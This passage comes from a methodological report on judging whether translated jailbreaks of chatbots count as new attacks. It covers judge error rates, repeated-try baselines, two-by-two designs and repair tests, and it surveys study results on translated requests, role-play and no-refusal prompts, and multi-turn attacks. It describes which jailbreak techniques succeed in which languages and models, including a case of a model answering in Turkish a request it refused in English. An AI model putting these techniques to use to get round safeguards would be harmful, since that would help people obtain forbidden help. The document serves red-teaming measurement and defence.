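Even a judge with good instructions may make more mistakes in one language than in another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

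reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 10% of requests in both English and Zulu, and the judge recognises 90% of those successes in each language. It also wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes in English and 20% in Zulu, where it often mistakes fluent nonsense for an answer. The reported success rate is then 9% + 1.8% = 10.8% for English and 9% + 18% = 27% for Zulu. The judge's errors account for the whole difference, so the higher rate doesn't show that the Zulu version is a new or stronger attack.

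A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still give them different attack success rates when the true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on both models, and half the attacks on each truly succeed. The judge's labels give a success rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

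Two sources give good reason to expect such differences between languages. Bin Safi had two models judge whether answers engaged with the request. On samples of 60 to 107 answers per script, the models agreed 99% of the time for English and 95% for Arabic, but only 77% for Arabizi and 75% for Hindi written in Latin letters. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that automated judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, and that many studies rely on a single judge.

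Human checks help only if testers report the results for each language. For *IndicSafe* (2026), bilingual reviewers checked GPT-4o's verdicts on a 5% sample of answers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but a single figure for twelve languages could hide poor agreement in some of them.

Translating the answers into English before judging them means the judge doesn't have to process languages such as Zulu, but it adds translation errors. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) leaves the answers untranslated because this was more accurate in its preliminary experiments. Native speakers also labeled 100 answers in each of nine languages. The reported agreement scores, from 0.70 to 0.86, measure how well the speakers agreed with one another, so the judge's accuracy in each language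 remains unclear.

Refusals are easier to judge than harm. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, compared two automated judges with human labels on 185 answers to prompts written in English, Chinese, Spanish or a mixture. The judges' agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.92 and 0.95 on whether the model had refused, but only 0.78 and 0.76 on whether it had given useful help with something harmful. A tester who can have only a few answers checked by humans should mostly choose those that look like successful attacks.

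### When asking again would have worked

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering a request it usually refuses, whatever the language. A tester who translates the request into 18 languages has a 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%, chance of getting an answer in at least one of them. If that language is Guaraní, the tester could easily report a Guaraní jailbreak, but asking 18 times in English would have been just as likely to get an answer.

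To test the effect of repetition, Nguyen and colleagues first sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests once, and none succeeded according to any of the three judges. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, using the default level of randomness in Ollama, a program for running open models. By the StrongREJECT-style judge, half of the requests got at least one successful answer. The share was 100% by keyword matching and 80% by the classifier, while an informal reading of the answers suggested about 42%.

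Some published jailbreaks may add little to simply resending the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 50 times with the randomness turned up. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best jailbreak scored 88% and many others scored below 60%. The two studies didn't use identical judges. Some of the supposedly harmful requests are also innocuous (one asks for tips on using adult dating apps), so the 83% overstates how often the model gave forbidden help. Even with these caveats, the result casts doubt on the value of any jailbreak that scores 60% with the same number of tries.

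The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, an automated rewriting attack initially beat nested fiction 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed nested fiction five answers instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, nested fiction led 66% to 16%.

The formula is only a rough guide, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5%, but at least one of 18 tries succeeds on 42% of the requests instead of 60%. More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge marks 1% of failed tries as successes, and these mistakes are independent, 18 failed tries produce at least one false success about 17% of the time.

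A fair test compares an attack that tries 18 languages with 18 tries in English, using the same settings and judge. Without that baseline, even a large gain from trying several languages is hard to interpret. In Deng and colleagues' test of GPT-4, attacks succeeded 6% of the time on average in a single language and 27% of the time across nine languages. Nine independent tries at 6% would succeed at least once 43% of the time, so the 27% isn't in itself evidence that changing the language helped.

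### Comparing request by request

Suppose a tester runs the English role-play and its translation once each on the same 100 requests. In this invented example, the English version succeeds on 10 requests, the translation on 30, and both on 8:

| | Translation succeeds | Translation fails |
|---|---|---|
| English succeeds | 8 | 2 |
| English fails | 22 | 68 |

McNemar's test compares the versions using only the 24 requests on which they had different results. If the two versions were equally effective, each of these requests would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

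(22 − 2)² / (22 + 2) = 16.7

and chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives a probability of about 0.00004 for a split at least as uneven as 2 to 22. The translation is clearly more effective on these requests.

The tester should also run the English version a second time. Suppose it succeeds on 11 requests, 7 of which also succeeded in the first run. Then 3 requests succeeded only in the first run and 4 only in the second, so the two English runs differ on 7 requests, compared with 24 for English and the translation.

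This second run is especially useful when the totals are equal. If each version had succeeded on 12 requests where the other failed, McNemar's test would show no difference, because it only measures whether one version succeeds more often than the other. But their results would differ on 24 requests, far more than the 7 expected from repeating the English prompt. That would suggest the versions work on different requests and an attacker would gain from having both. Several repeats would give a steadier baseline than one.

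Testing many languages makes false discoveries more likely. If translation has no effect and a tester runs 18 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is again about 60%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 18, which gives about 0.3% for each test. The p-value for the split of 2 to 22 is still well below that.

Zhou and colleagues used this kind of test to find out which part of a request matters in translation. They divided 190 harmful requests into the words that ask for something, such as "write a script", and the words that describe the harmful act. They then translated one part or the other into Chinese or Spanish and compared how often models refused. In three of the four comparisons on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the models refused less often when the harmful part was translated. Among requests that a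 model refused in only one version, the splits were 12 to 2, 13 to 3 and 12 to 2. Each difference would be significant on its own, but none was after correction for multiple tests.

In a follow-up on Mistral Small 4, the split for Spanish was 28 to 2, and this result did survive. On GPT-5.4 mini, the split was 1 to 0 because that model refused nearly everything. The harmful part is usually longer, so the amount of translated text may explain some of the effect.

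A result that isn't significant doesn't establish that two versions are the same. If their outcomes differ on only five requests, even a 5 to 0 split gives a p-value of 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Duplicate requests cause the opposite error by making the evidence for a difference look stronger than it is. If most of the 22 one-sided successes came from near-copies of one request, the test would count the same evidence many times.

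### Response profiles over many models

The Mistral and GPT-5.4 mini results show why one model isn't enough. A response profile records how an attack performs over a fixed set of requests, models and languages. The simplest form has one success rate per model, as in this invented example:

| Version | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English role-play | 60% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 27.5% |
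| English paraphrase | 55% | 12% | 38% | 0% | 26.3% |
| Zulu translation | 20% | 50% | 45% | 0% | 28.8% |

The averages are almost equal, but the paraphrase differs from the original by about 2 percentage points per model, and the Zulu version by about 21. Under the response rule, the paraphrase is a duplicate and the translation is new, provided that repeated runs of the English prompt don't vary by as much as 21 points. Model D refuses all three versions, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

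In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code. They ran the attacks on ten models, with requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge, and tabulated the success rates. On GPT-5.1, the attacks had an average success rate of 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. The attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 succeeded every time on Qwen3 14B and never on GPT-OSS-120B.

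Whole families of attacks also rank differently from one model to another. Attacks that put the request inside code or another structured format succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. On GPT-4, attacks that adapt to the model's answers succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many independent variants. On GPT-5.1, the adaptive attacks did worse, succeeding 26.8% of the time compared with 50.9%. In slides for the ICML 2026 conference, Fang and colleagues conclude that a model has a "mechanism-specific vulnerability profile" instead of a single robustness score.

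A table of success rates by model is less useful for deciding which attacks are the same. Nested fiction, an automated search and an obfuscation attack all scored 0% on GPT-5.1, but they have little else in common. Every attack scored at least 50% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and several reached 100%. Models that an attack breaks some of the time are the most informative. The rates also don't show which requests succeeded, so two attacks that both scored 50% might have succeeded on entirely different requests.

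The code that carries out an attack can matter as much as the attack. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the published paper alone and once from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the gap was 48.6 percentage points. Two teams could therefore implement the same attack and get profiles different enough to count as two attacks. Comparing an original with its translation avoids some of this problem if the tester uses the same code and number of tries for both.

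Success rates ignore what the answers contain. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used the answers themselves to compare 82 models from 24 providers. They sent the models the same attack prompts and embedded the answers. If μ(i, j) is the average embedding of model i's answers to prompt j, the distance between models i and k over m prompts is

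D(i, k) = √( (1/m) × Σ |μ(i, j) − μ(k, j)|² )

where the sum runs over the prompts. Models close together by this measure tended to have similar attack success rates. With answers to as few as five prompts from a new model, the researchers could predict its overall rate better than by averaging the rates of other models from the same provider.

This geometry places models, so it can't directly show whether two attacks are the same. A tester could reverse the idea and describe each attack by the answers it gets from a fixed set of models. Both attacks would need to use the same requests, because the subject of the requests strongly affects the result. Helm and colleagues found that categories of harm with similar meanings produced similar arrangements of the models, with a correlation of 0.649. For translated versions, the tester would also need an encoder that handles both languages well.

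The 82 models in the study fell into roughly three groups, so a profile built from ten similar models may be less informative than one built from three different ones.

### A useful difference or a misreading?

Response profiles measure whether a prompt gets an answer. This outcome matters to attackers and to anyone the answer might harm, who have little reason to care whether two prompts share a technique or a refusal direction. Response profiles work on closed models as well as open ones. They can also separate versions that a written classification groups together. In Minionese, for example, each of the four kinds of rewrite had its own pattern across languages.

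But this comparison can give a different result with each model release. Two prompts that get different responses today will look the same if the next model refuses both, and may get different responses again from the model after that. A tester may not know that the model has changed. When Zhou and colleagues queried Gemini and DeepSeek, neither provider reported the exact model version, so the results can be tied only to a product name and a date. Some of the model versions that Helm and colleagues used are no longer available.

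Open-weight models can serve as a fixed reference because anyone can keep a copy and rerun it years later, but they may be poor stand-ins for the models most people use. A catalogue of jailbreaks could include both open-weight and closed models, with dates for the closed ones, and call an attack "new" only relative to the models listed. This would be more accurate than a permanent label, though less convenient.

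The rule has a more serious problem when models misread the prompt. In Bin Safi's study, changing Arabic requests to Arabizi lowered refusal rates on all ten models, by 22.5 to 89 percentage points. Under a rule based on refusals, Arabizi would count as a new attack on all ten, although off-topic answers replaced most of the lost refusals. Poor translation can create similar differences, and *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* reports a strong correlation between translation quality and jailbreak success. Two Zulu translations of one prompt could count as two attacks because one translator was better.

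A tester can check for misreading by asking the model to decode the prompt before answering. Bin Safi had five models write each request in its ordinary script, then answer what they had written. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewrite. For Hindi in a Latin transcription, Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%. In such cases, the model had originally responded as it did mostly because it failed to work out the text.

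Zhou and colleagues instead asked Gemini to identify the request in each mixed-language prompt, and it identified both parts correctly for 70.4% of them. Among requests it identified correctly in both versions, refusal rates differed by 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, close to the overall difference of 5.3 points for each language. Misreading therefore probably wasn't the main cause of these differences. The check is imperfect because the requests Gemini identified correctly may also be easier or more familiar.

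A translation or paraphrase that models misread shouldn't count as a successful new attack, but it is worth keeping and retesting. The largest model in Bin Safi's study, Gemma 3 27B, gave the most on-topic answers to harmful Arabizi requests (14%) and the most answers with specific harmful content (4%). It also refused more of these requests than any other model. Understanding prompts better can evidently increase both refusals and harmful answers, so a prompt that only confuses a small model may become a working jailbreak on a more capable one.

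## What studies of jailbreaks across languages show

Researchers have been sending translated harmful requests to chatbots since 2023, but the success rates they publish don't all measure the same thing. Some are for translated requests alone, some are for translated requests inside an English jailbreak, and some are for jailbreaks entirely in another language. A tester who wants to know whether the Zulu role-play is a new attack has to distinguish these.

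### The 2023 results

Yong sent GPT-4 the 520 AdvBench requests in English and twelve other languages, without any jailbreak technique. Google Translate produced the prompts and turned the answers back into English. People then labelled each answer as on-topic help, a refusal or unclear:

| Language | Help | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
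| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guaraní | 16% | 18% | 66% |

An attacker who could try all four low-resource languages got help with 79% of the requests, compared with 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. Extra tries don't explain the low-resource result, because four independent tries at the English rate would succeed on only about 4% of requests, while a single try in Zulu succeeded on 53%. The Zulu rate nearly matched the 56% for AIM, a popular English role-play jailbreak, although AIM's answers were more detailed.

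GPT-4 rarely refused or helped with requests in Hmong. It often translated Hmong and Guaraní requests into English instead of answering them. Sometimes it misread a request, for example by mistaking a computer script for a theatre script. Yong didn't investigate whether these failures came from bad translations or from GPT-4 being weak in these languages.

For their accidental scenario, Deng and colleagues sent 315 translated requests alone, and for the deliberate one they added AIM in English. The share of unsafe answers was as follows:

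| Model | Plain English | AIM and English request | Plain translation | AIM and translated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 72.1% | 10.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 28.3% | 6.0% | 40.7% |

Without the AIM jailbreak, ChatGPT's rate was 4.3% in high-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource ones. With AIM, the rates were nearly equal, at 81.9% and 79.4%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak affected ChatGPT's response so strongly that the language made little difference.

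Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 745 questions and seven jailbreak templates in nine languages. GPT-4 resisted the templates better than GPT-3.5 did, but was not markedly better on plain questions. Comparing studies by their language labels can mislead, because Li, Shi and colleagues class Chinese as low-resource and Swahili as high-resource, the reverse of Deng and colleagues, although both groups use data from the same web archive.

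### Three questions and four success rates

Papers on multilingual jailbreaks often merge three questions:

- Does a plain harmful request succeed once someone translates it?
- Does a technique that works in English still work in translation?
- Does translation add anything to a technique that already works?

A tester can answer all three with a two-by-two design that uses the same requests, judge and number of tries throughout:

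| | Plain request | Request with technique |
|---|---|---|
| English | a | b |
| Other language | c | d |

The effect of translating a plain request is c − a, and the effect of translating a request that uses the technique is d − b. To find out whether the technique carries over to the other language, the tester compares its gain in that language, d − c, with its gain in English, b − a.

The rate d alone isn't enough to answer any of these questions. Suppose the Zulu role-play succeeds on half of the requests. If plain Zulu requests also succeed on half, the role-play has added nothing. If the plain requests succeed on 2%, the role-play has carried over well.

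In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter measured all four rates for six models and ten languages, using HarmBench and AdvBench. They tried two techniques. One rewrites the request as a formula in formal logic, and they translated only the names inside the formula. The other surrounds the request with rules against refusing, using a prompt its inventors had tuned for GPT-4o.

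The next table shows two of their HarmBench results for the no-refusal prompt beside Deng and colleagues' results for ChatGPT. The last column is d − b − c + a, which is zero if the combined effect of language and technique equals the sum of their separate effects, positive if it is larger, and negative if it is smaller.

| Model and language | a | b | c | d | Last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
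| ChatGPT, nine languages, AIM in English | 0.6% | 72.1% | 10.2% | 80.9% | −0.7 |
| ChatGPT, nine languages, AIM translated | 0.6% | 72.1% | 10.2% | 58.7% | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Telugu | 6.0% | 94.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | −78.5 |
| GPT-4o, Bengali | 4.0% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 82.0% | +63.0 |

Translating only the request raised the success rate by about nine points, with or without the English AIM prompt. Translating AIM as well made the attack weaker than the English original. On Llama, the no-refusal prompt added 88.5 points in English but only 10 in Telugu. On GPT-4o, translation into Bengali and the no-refusal prompt each had little effect alone, but together they succeeded on 82% of the requests.

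The last column is harder to interpret when success rates are near 0% or 100%. Translating plain requests into Telugu raised their success rate on Llama by 44 points, but the English jailbreak already succeeded 94.5% of the time, so translation could add at most 5.5 points to it. Even a 100% success rate in Telugu would have given −38.5 in the last column. The rest of the −78.5 reflects a real loss, since the jailbreak's success rate was 34.5 points lower in Telugu than in English.

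Another useful baseline is an attacker who sends the plain translation and the English jailbreak as two separate prompts. If their successes are independent, at least one works with probability

1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)

For Deng and colleagues' results, this gives 75% on ChatGPT and 33% on GPT-4. Combining AIM and the translated request in one prompt gave 81% and 41%. Some requests are probably easy in both forms, which would make the true figures for separate prompts lower than 75% and 33%. So the combination seems to have done more than give the attacker a second attempt.

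### Plain requests after 2023

Plain translation has become much less effective against leading commercial models. When Yong tested GPT-4 in 2023, it helped with 13.3% of the AdvBench requests in Bengali. Atil and colleagues later tested GPT-4o on the same requests in Bengali, and 0.8% of its answers were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to at most 1.5% of the AdvBench requests in any of the ten languages tested. Yong used human labels, while Atil and colleagues used a model as judge, but this difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop in Bengali.

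*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, by Marx and Dunaiski, supports the same conclusion for four African languages: Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They sent 47 translated requests to seven commercial models, each in a single message. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a jailbreak success rate above 10%, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The seven models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old.

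Marx and Dunaiski's account of the change since 2023 wrongly contrasts their low success rates with an 83.49% rate for Swahili on ChatGPT, which they take from Deng and colleagues. That rate was for requests combined with the AIM jailbreak prompt. Plain Swahili requests succeeded only 7.9% of the time, less often than Marx and Dunaiski's did on DeepSeek. The Swahili results are therefore no evidence that plain translation attacks have become dramatically less successful. The Bengali comparison is better evidence, as is the fall in the Zulu success rate from 53% on GPT-4 to at most 17.4%, though the Zulu studies used different requests.

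Translation alone still jailbreaks some open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 6% of HarmBench prompts in English, but to between 42% and 54% in Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Ifebi and colleagues found even higher rates for the same model in Zulu and Yoruba, though their judge was lenient.

#### Does distance from the main language predict success?

Safety training done mostly in one language may protect a model less in languages very different from that one. Silva and Westphall tested this idea in *Além da Distância Linguística*, a 2026 paper in Portuguese. They used eight assistants built for Portuguese, Italian, Swedish or Bulgarian, choosing for each language one they expected to be weak on safety and one they expected to be stronger. They sent each assistant 4,021 plain requests from StrongREJECT, spread across thirteen languages.

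Before the analysis, the researchers hypothesized that jailbreak success would rise with a language's distance from the model's main language, that it would be lower in languages the model handles well, and that distance would be the stronger and more stable predictor. The results supported none of these hypotheses. In five of the eight models, success tended to fall with distance. In the main statistical analysis, which accounted for differences between models, jailbreaks were more likely to succeed in languages where a model did better on a reading test.

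The distance measure may partly explain this result. It comes from URIEL+, a database of linguistic features, and it puts Bulgarian slightly closer to Portuguese than Spanish is, and Norwegian farther from Portuguese than Arabic is. The study is therefore better evidence against using this measure to choose test languages than it is evidence that linguistic distance has no effect.

The Swahili results suggest why no simple ranking of languages works. The three most cautious assistants gave unsafe answers to 5–9% of requests in their main languages, but to 18–41% in Swahili. The other five gave unsafe answers to 59–92% of requests in their main languages, but to only 3–13% in Swahili. The cautious models seem to handle Swahili well enough to help but not to refuse reliably. The others probably handle it too poorly to give an answer that StrongREJECT would count as useful.

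### Techniques in translation

Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer for plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They base this largely on how the languages rank within each model. Averaging their published HarmBench rates over the six models gives a less uniform picture:

| Prompt | Four high-resource languages | Three low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
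| Plain request | 8.0% | 27.6% |
| Logic formula | 52.0% | 36.8% |
| No-refusal prompt | 62.0% | 64.5% |

The reversal is clear for the logic formula. A model has to decode the formula before it can answer, and Atil and colleagues suggest that models do this better in languages they handle well. For the no-refusal prompt, the averages are nearly equal because opposite results on different models offset each other. The prompt worked better in English than in Telugu on Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen models, but worse on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers did not count invalid answers as unsafe, so a low unsafe rate may reflect misunderstanding as well as refusal.

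#### English attacks on South Asian texts

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested twelve models in twelve South Asian languages and scored the answers without a judge. In the main part of the benchmark, each model has to return a short structured record with its decision (refuse, comply or abstain) and a reason. A program reads the decision and counts unreadable records as abstentions. In a smaller part, models answer freely and the program searches for refusal phrases in each language. This makes the scores repeatable and avoids a judge that reads Odia worse than Hindi.

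The transfer test used English attack instructions placed around texts in the twelve languages. The average success rate ranged from about 0.59 in Nepali to just under 0.70 in Urdu. Depending on the language, the rate was 0.68 to 0.77 for attacks requiring the answer in a particular data format and 0.46 to 0.61 for attacks meant to override earlier instructions. Format attacks were more successful on eleven of the twelve models.

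The attacks surround harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text, and an attack "succeeds" when the model agrees to do the task, so these figures don't measure how often a model gives harmful help. Models that could answer freely did so at least 93% of the time, as they should for a harmless task. The benchmark also includes harmful requests, but without the attack instructions. It has no English texts, so there is no English rate to compare with the 0.59 to 0.70. The results show that English instructions still influence models when the rest of the prompt is in another language, but not whether a jailbreak for harmful requests would carry over as well.

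Success fell from 0.76 to 0.42 when the researchers converted the texts to Latin letters. If the task is harmless, the drop could be due to the models handling the text less well rather than to better safeguards.

#### Conversations instead of single messages

A multi-turn jailbreak spreads a harmful request over several messages that look less suspicious individually. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 such conversations from a collection of successful English jailbreaks and translated them automatically. They also asked people to correct the opening message and then carry on the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's answers. The average success rates were:

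| Language | Automatic | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Multi-turn jailbreaks work in all five languages, including those where single messages mostly failed. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower automatic success rates in Zulu and Xhosa to poor translation, and see the human testers' gains as confirmation. But human testers also gained 15.3 points in English, where they had nothing to translate, more than the 12.7 they gained in Zulu. Much of the gain may therefore come from adapting the conversation. The paper's conclusion gives the Zulu gain as 30.6%, which doesn't match the 12.7 points in its results.

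Success rates also depended heavily on individual skill, ranging from 29% to 79% among the three Zulu testers. That gap is wider than the one between Zulu and English. The human testing was small, with only one tester for Swahili.

The choice of conversations probably favours English, because each had already worked in English on some model and none was chosen for working in Zulu. Most studies of transfer have this problem, since they start from techniques developed in English. A fairer test would also translate techniques that work in Zulu into English.

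### Adding a language to a technique that works

Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, tested whether adding a second language strengthens an attack that already works. The attack presents a harmful request as a missing entry in a data table. Against two Gemini 2.5 models, plain English requests succeeded at most 7% of the time, while the English attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. When Addagada added an instruction to write the answer in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, the success rate fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons, in one case from 100% to 33%.

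The drop is real, but the study's design limits what we can conclude from it. The prompt stayed in English, and only the language requested for the answer changed. The study didn't test plain requests with answers in the other languages, so it lacks one of the four rates. Three of the eleven drops start from an English rate of 100%, so the rate in another language could only stay the same or fall. With 30 requests in each condition, a single request changes a rate by about three percentage points.

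In the case with the steepest drop, Addagada found that Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the language instruction and answered in English for 78% to 89% of the financial-crime prompts that requested Spanish or Arabic. The instruction itself seems to have made refusal more likely. These results cover one attack on two models and provide little evidence about fully translated jailbreaks.

*Beyond Words* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) tested requests in each of seven languages, both as text and as pictures of the text, with and without a separate instruction to ignore safeguards. On GPT-4.1 mini, both text versions succeeded 1% to 3% of the time in every language. These results can't show whether the technique carries over from English to other languages, because it rarely worked in English either.

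With pictures, success rates differed by language. Without the extra instruction, GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful answers to 5% of the pictures in English, 21% in Slovenian and 32% in Valencian, a variety of Catalan. On Llama 4 Scout, English attacks succeeded more often than Slovenian ones as text (11% against 5%) but less often as pictures (4% against 22%), so a tester who used only text would have concluded that the model was safer in Slovenian.

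The no-refusal prompt never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 on HarmBench requests in English, but it succeeded on 44% of them in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili. In one example, Claude declined the English version, pointing out that the user was trying to get forbidden instructions, but answered the Turkish version in detail. Plain requests succeeded only 5% of the time in Turkish and 6% in Swahili, so the language alone didn't produce this effect.

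### What success and failure in another language imply

A technique that works about equally well in two languages probably exploits the same weakness in both, provided that translated requests mostly fail without it. This fits the evidence that models use much the same refusal direction across many languages. Equal success rates don't prove that the weakness is the same, because two different failures can produce them. A high rate is much weaker evidence in a language where requests already succeed without the technique, since translation alone may explain the success.

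A technique can stop working in translation for at least three reasons. The model's safeguards may respond differently in that language, the translation may have damaged the technique, or the model may understand the language too poorly to follow the prompt. Only the first would suggest that the English and translated versions depend on different weaknesses.

The tester can separate these explanations with a few extra prompts. First, a bilingual reader should correct the translated technique, and the tester should run it again. If it still fails, the tester can replace the harmful request with a harmless one. A model that won't stay in character to give a cake recipe in Zulu probably hasn't understood the role-play. If the model gives the recipe in character but refuses the harmful request, a difference in safeguards is a more likely explanation.

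Deng and colleagues' results show why a third version of the prompt is useful. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 80.9% of translated requests when AIM was in English, but to 58.7% when Google Translate had translated AIM into the request's language. The requests didn't change much, so the drop must come mainly from translating AIM. It was largest in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT didn't fully understand the translated instructions, but poor translation would produce the same pattern.

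#### Translation quality

Translation quality is a confounder because it varies with the language and can itself affect the result. Marx and Dunaiski found a correlation of up to 0.92 between translation quality and jailbreak success. But Afrikaans had the best translations, followed by Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa, and the amount of web text in each language follows nearly the same order. The models may just be better at Afrikaans, and the correlation can't show which explanation is right.

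Poor translation does not always weaken an attack. In Deng and colleagues' study, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 11.2% of machine-translated requests and 10.2% of human-translated ones. A mistranslation can lose the harmful meaning, but it might also remove a word that would have triggered a refusal. It is therefore safer to check each prompt than to assume that bad translations only lower the measured rate of unsafe answers.

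Researchers have checked their translations in different ways. Marx and Dunaiski kept only prompts whose back-translations scored well above average on three measures, which left them with small samples. Silva and Westphall had a model review 148 suspicious translations and removed 48, most often in Finnish and Ukrainian, but no human checked the model's reviews. Derner and Batistič, who between them speak all seven languages in their study, read only a sample.

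A two-by-two design, which tests requests in two languages with and without the technique, reduces the effect of translation errors if the tester uses the same translated request in both conditions. A badly translated request then affects the results both with and without the technique. Errors in translating the technique still affect only the results with it, so that translation needs more careful checking.

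### Why a repeated discovery still needs testing

If the Zulu role-play succeeds on the same requests as the English one, while plain Zulu requests nearly always fail, the translation has revealed no new weakness. A bounty programme would then have little reason to pay for the same jailbreak twice. The developer still needs the Zulu result, because nobody could have known without it that the jailbreak works in Zulu, or how often.

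Results in one language are a poor guide to results in another. Llama 3.1 8B, which Silva and Westphall included for reference, gave unsafe answers to 3% of requests in English, 25% in Finnish and 39% in Swahili. Rates can also differ between languages that Deng and colleagues class as low-resource. In 2023, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28% of plain requests in Bengali and 8% in Swahili.

An average over subjects can hide further gaps. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT was especially likely to give unsafe answers about weapons in Bengali and about drug abuse in Thai. A Thai speaker can get such answers without attempting a jailbreak, so testers should include plain requests in each language even when they are studying a jailbreak technique.

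They should include harmless requests too. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) points out that the boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts is often less clear in low-resource languages, so detection systems have more trouble telling the two apart. A filter that stops the Zulu role-play could therefore also block Zulu speakers writing ordinary fiction.

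## Testing whether one fix stops both versions

Under the defender's rule, two versions are one attack if a repair built from one also stops the other. To test this, a developer can repair a model against the English role-play, with a new filter or further refusal training, and then try the Zulu translation on the repaired model. The rule needs a limit on false alarms, because a filter that blocks everything in Zulu would stop the translation without recognising the role-play.

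### Running the test

1. Collect prompts for each version and keep only those that got a forbidden answer from the unrepaired model. Otherwise the repair gets credit for stopping prompts that never worked.
2. Build a repair from one version alone. Use different requests for building and for testing, so that a filter can't succeed by memorising the requests.
3. Try the repaired model on the versions left out, and on an unrelated attack for comparison.
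4. Send harmless prompts of the same kind in the same languages, and count how many the repair blocks.
5. Return to the unrepaired model, build a repair from another version, and repeat the test.

An invented example shows why the last step matters:

| Prompts | Blocked by the repair from English | Blocked by the repair from Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| English role-play | 99% | 93% |
| English paraphrase | 96% | 91% |
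| French translation | 90% | 89% |
| Zulu translation | 35% | 98% |
| Unrelated encoded attack | 4% | 5% |
| Harmless English role-play | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless Zulu role-play | 1% | 9% |

The fix trained on English examples also stops the paraphrase and the French version, so those count as duplicates, but it misses about two-thirds of the Zulu prompts. The fix trained on Zulu examples stops nearly all the English prompts. This could happen if the filter already handles English well. Training on Zulu examples would then help it recognise the role-play, while training on English examples would help it recognise little more than a few English phrases.

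The count then depends on which version somebody reports first, because the Zulu prompt is a new attack if it arrives after the English one, while the English prompt is a duplicate if it arrives second. The 9% false-alarm rate also suggests that the filter repaired with the Zulu prompt has partly learned to flag Zulu role-play in general. A fair comparison would require adjusting both filters to the same false-alarm rate and measuring again.

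### Leaving out one type of jailbreak

Detector research includes a close relative of this test. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a detector on every type of jailbreak except one, then tested it on the missing type. The detector was a version of BERT, a small language model that developers often adapt for sorting texts. When its training included all the types, it missed 1.7% of jailbreaks on average. With one type left out, it missed the following shares of that type:

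| Type left out | Missed |
|---|---|
| Playing a character | 4% |
| Acting as a superior model | 0% |
| Entering an unrestricted "sudo" mode | 0% |
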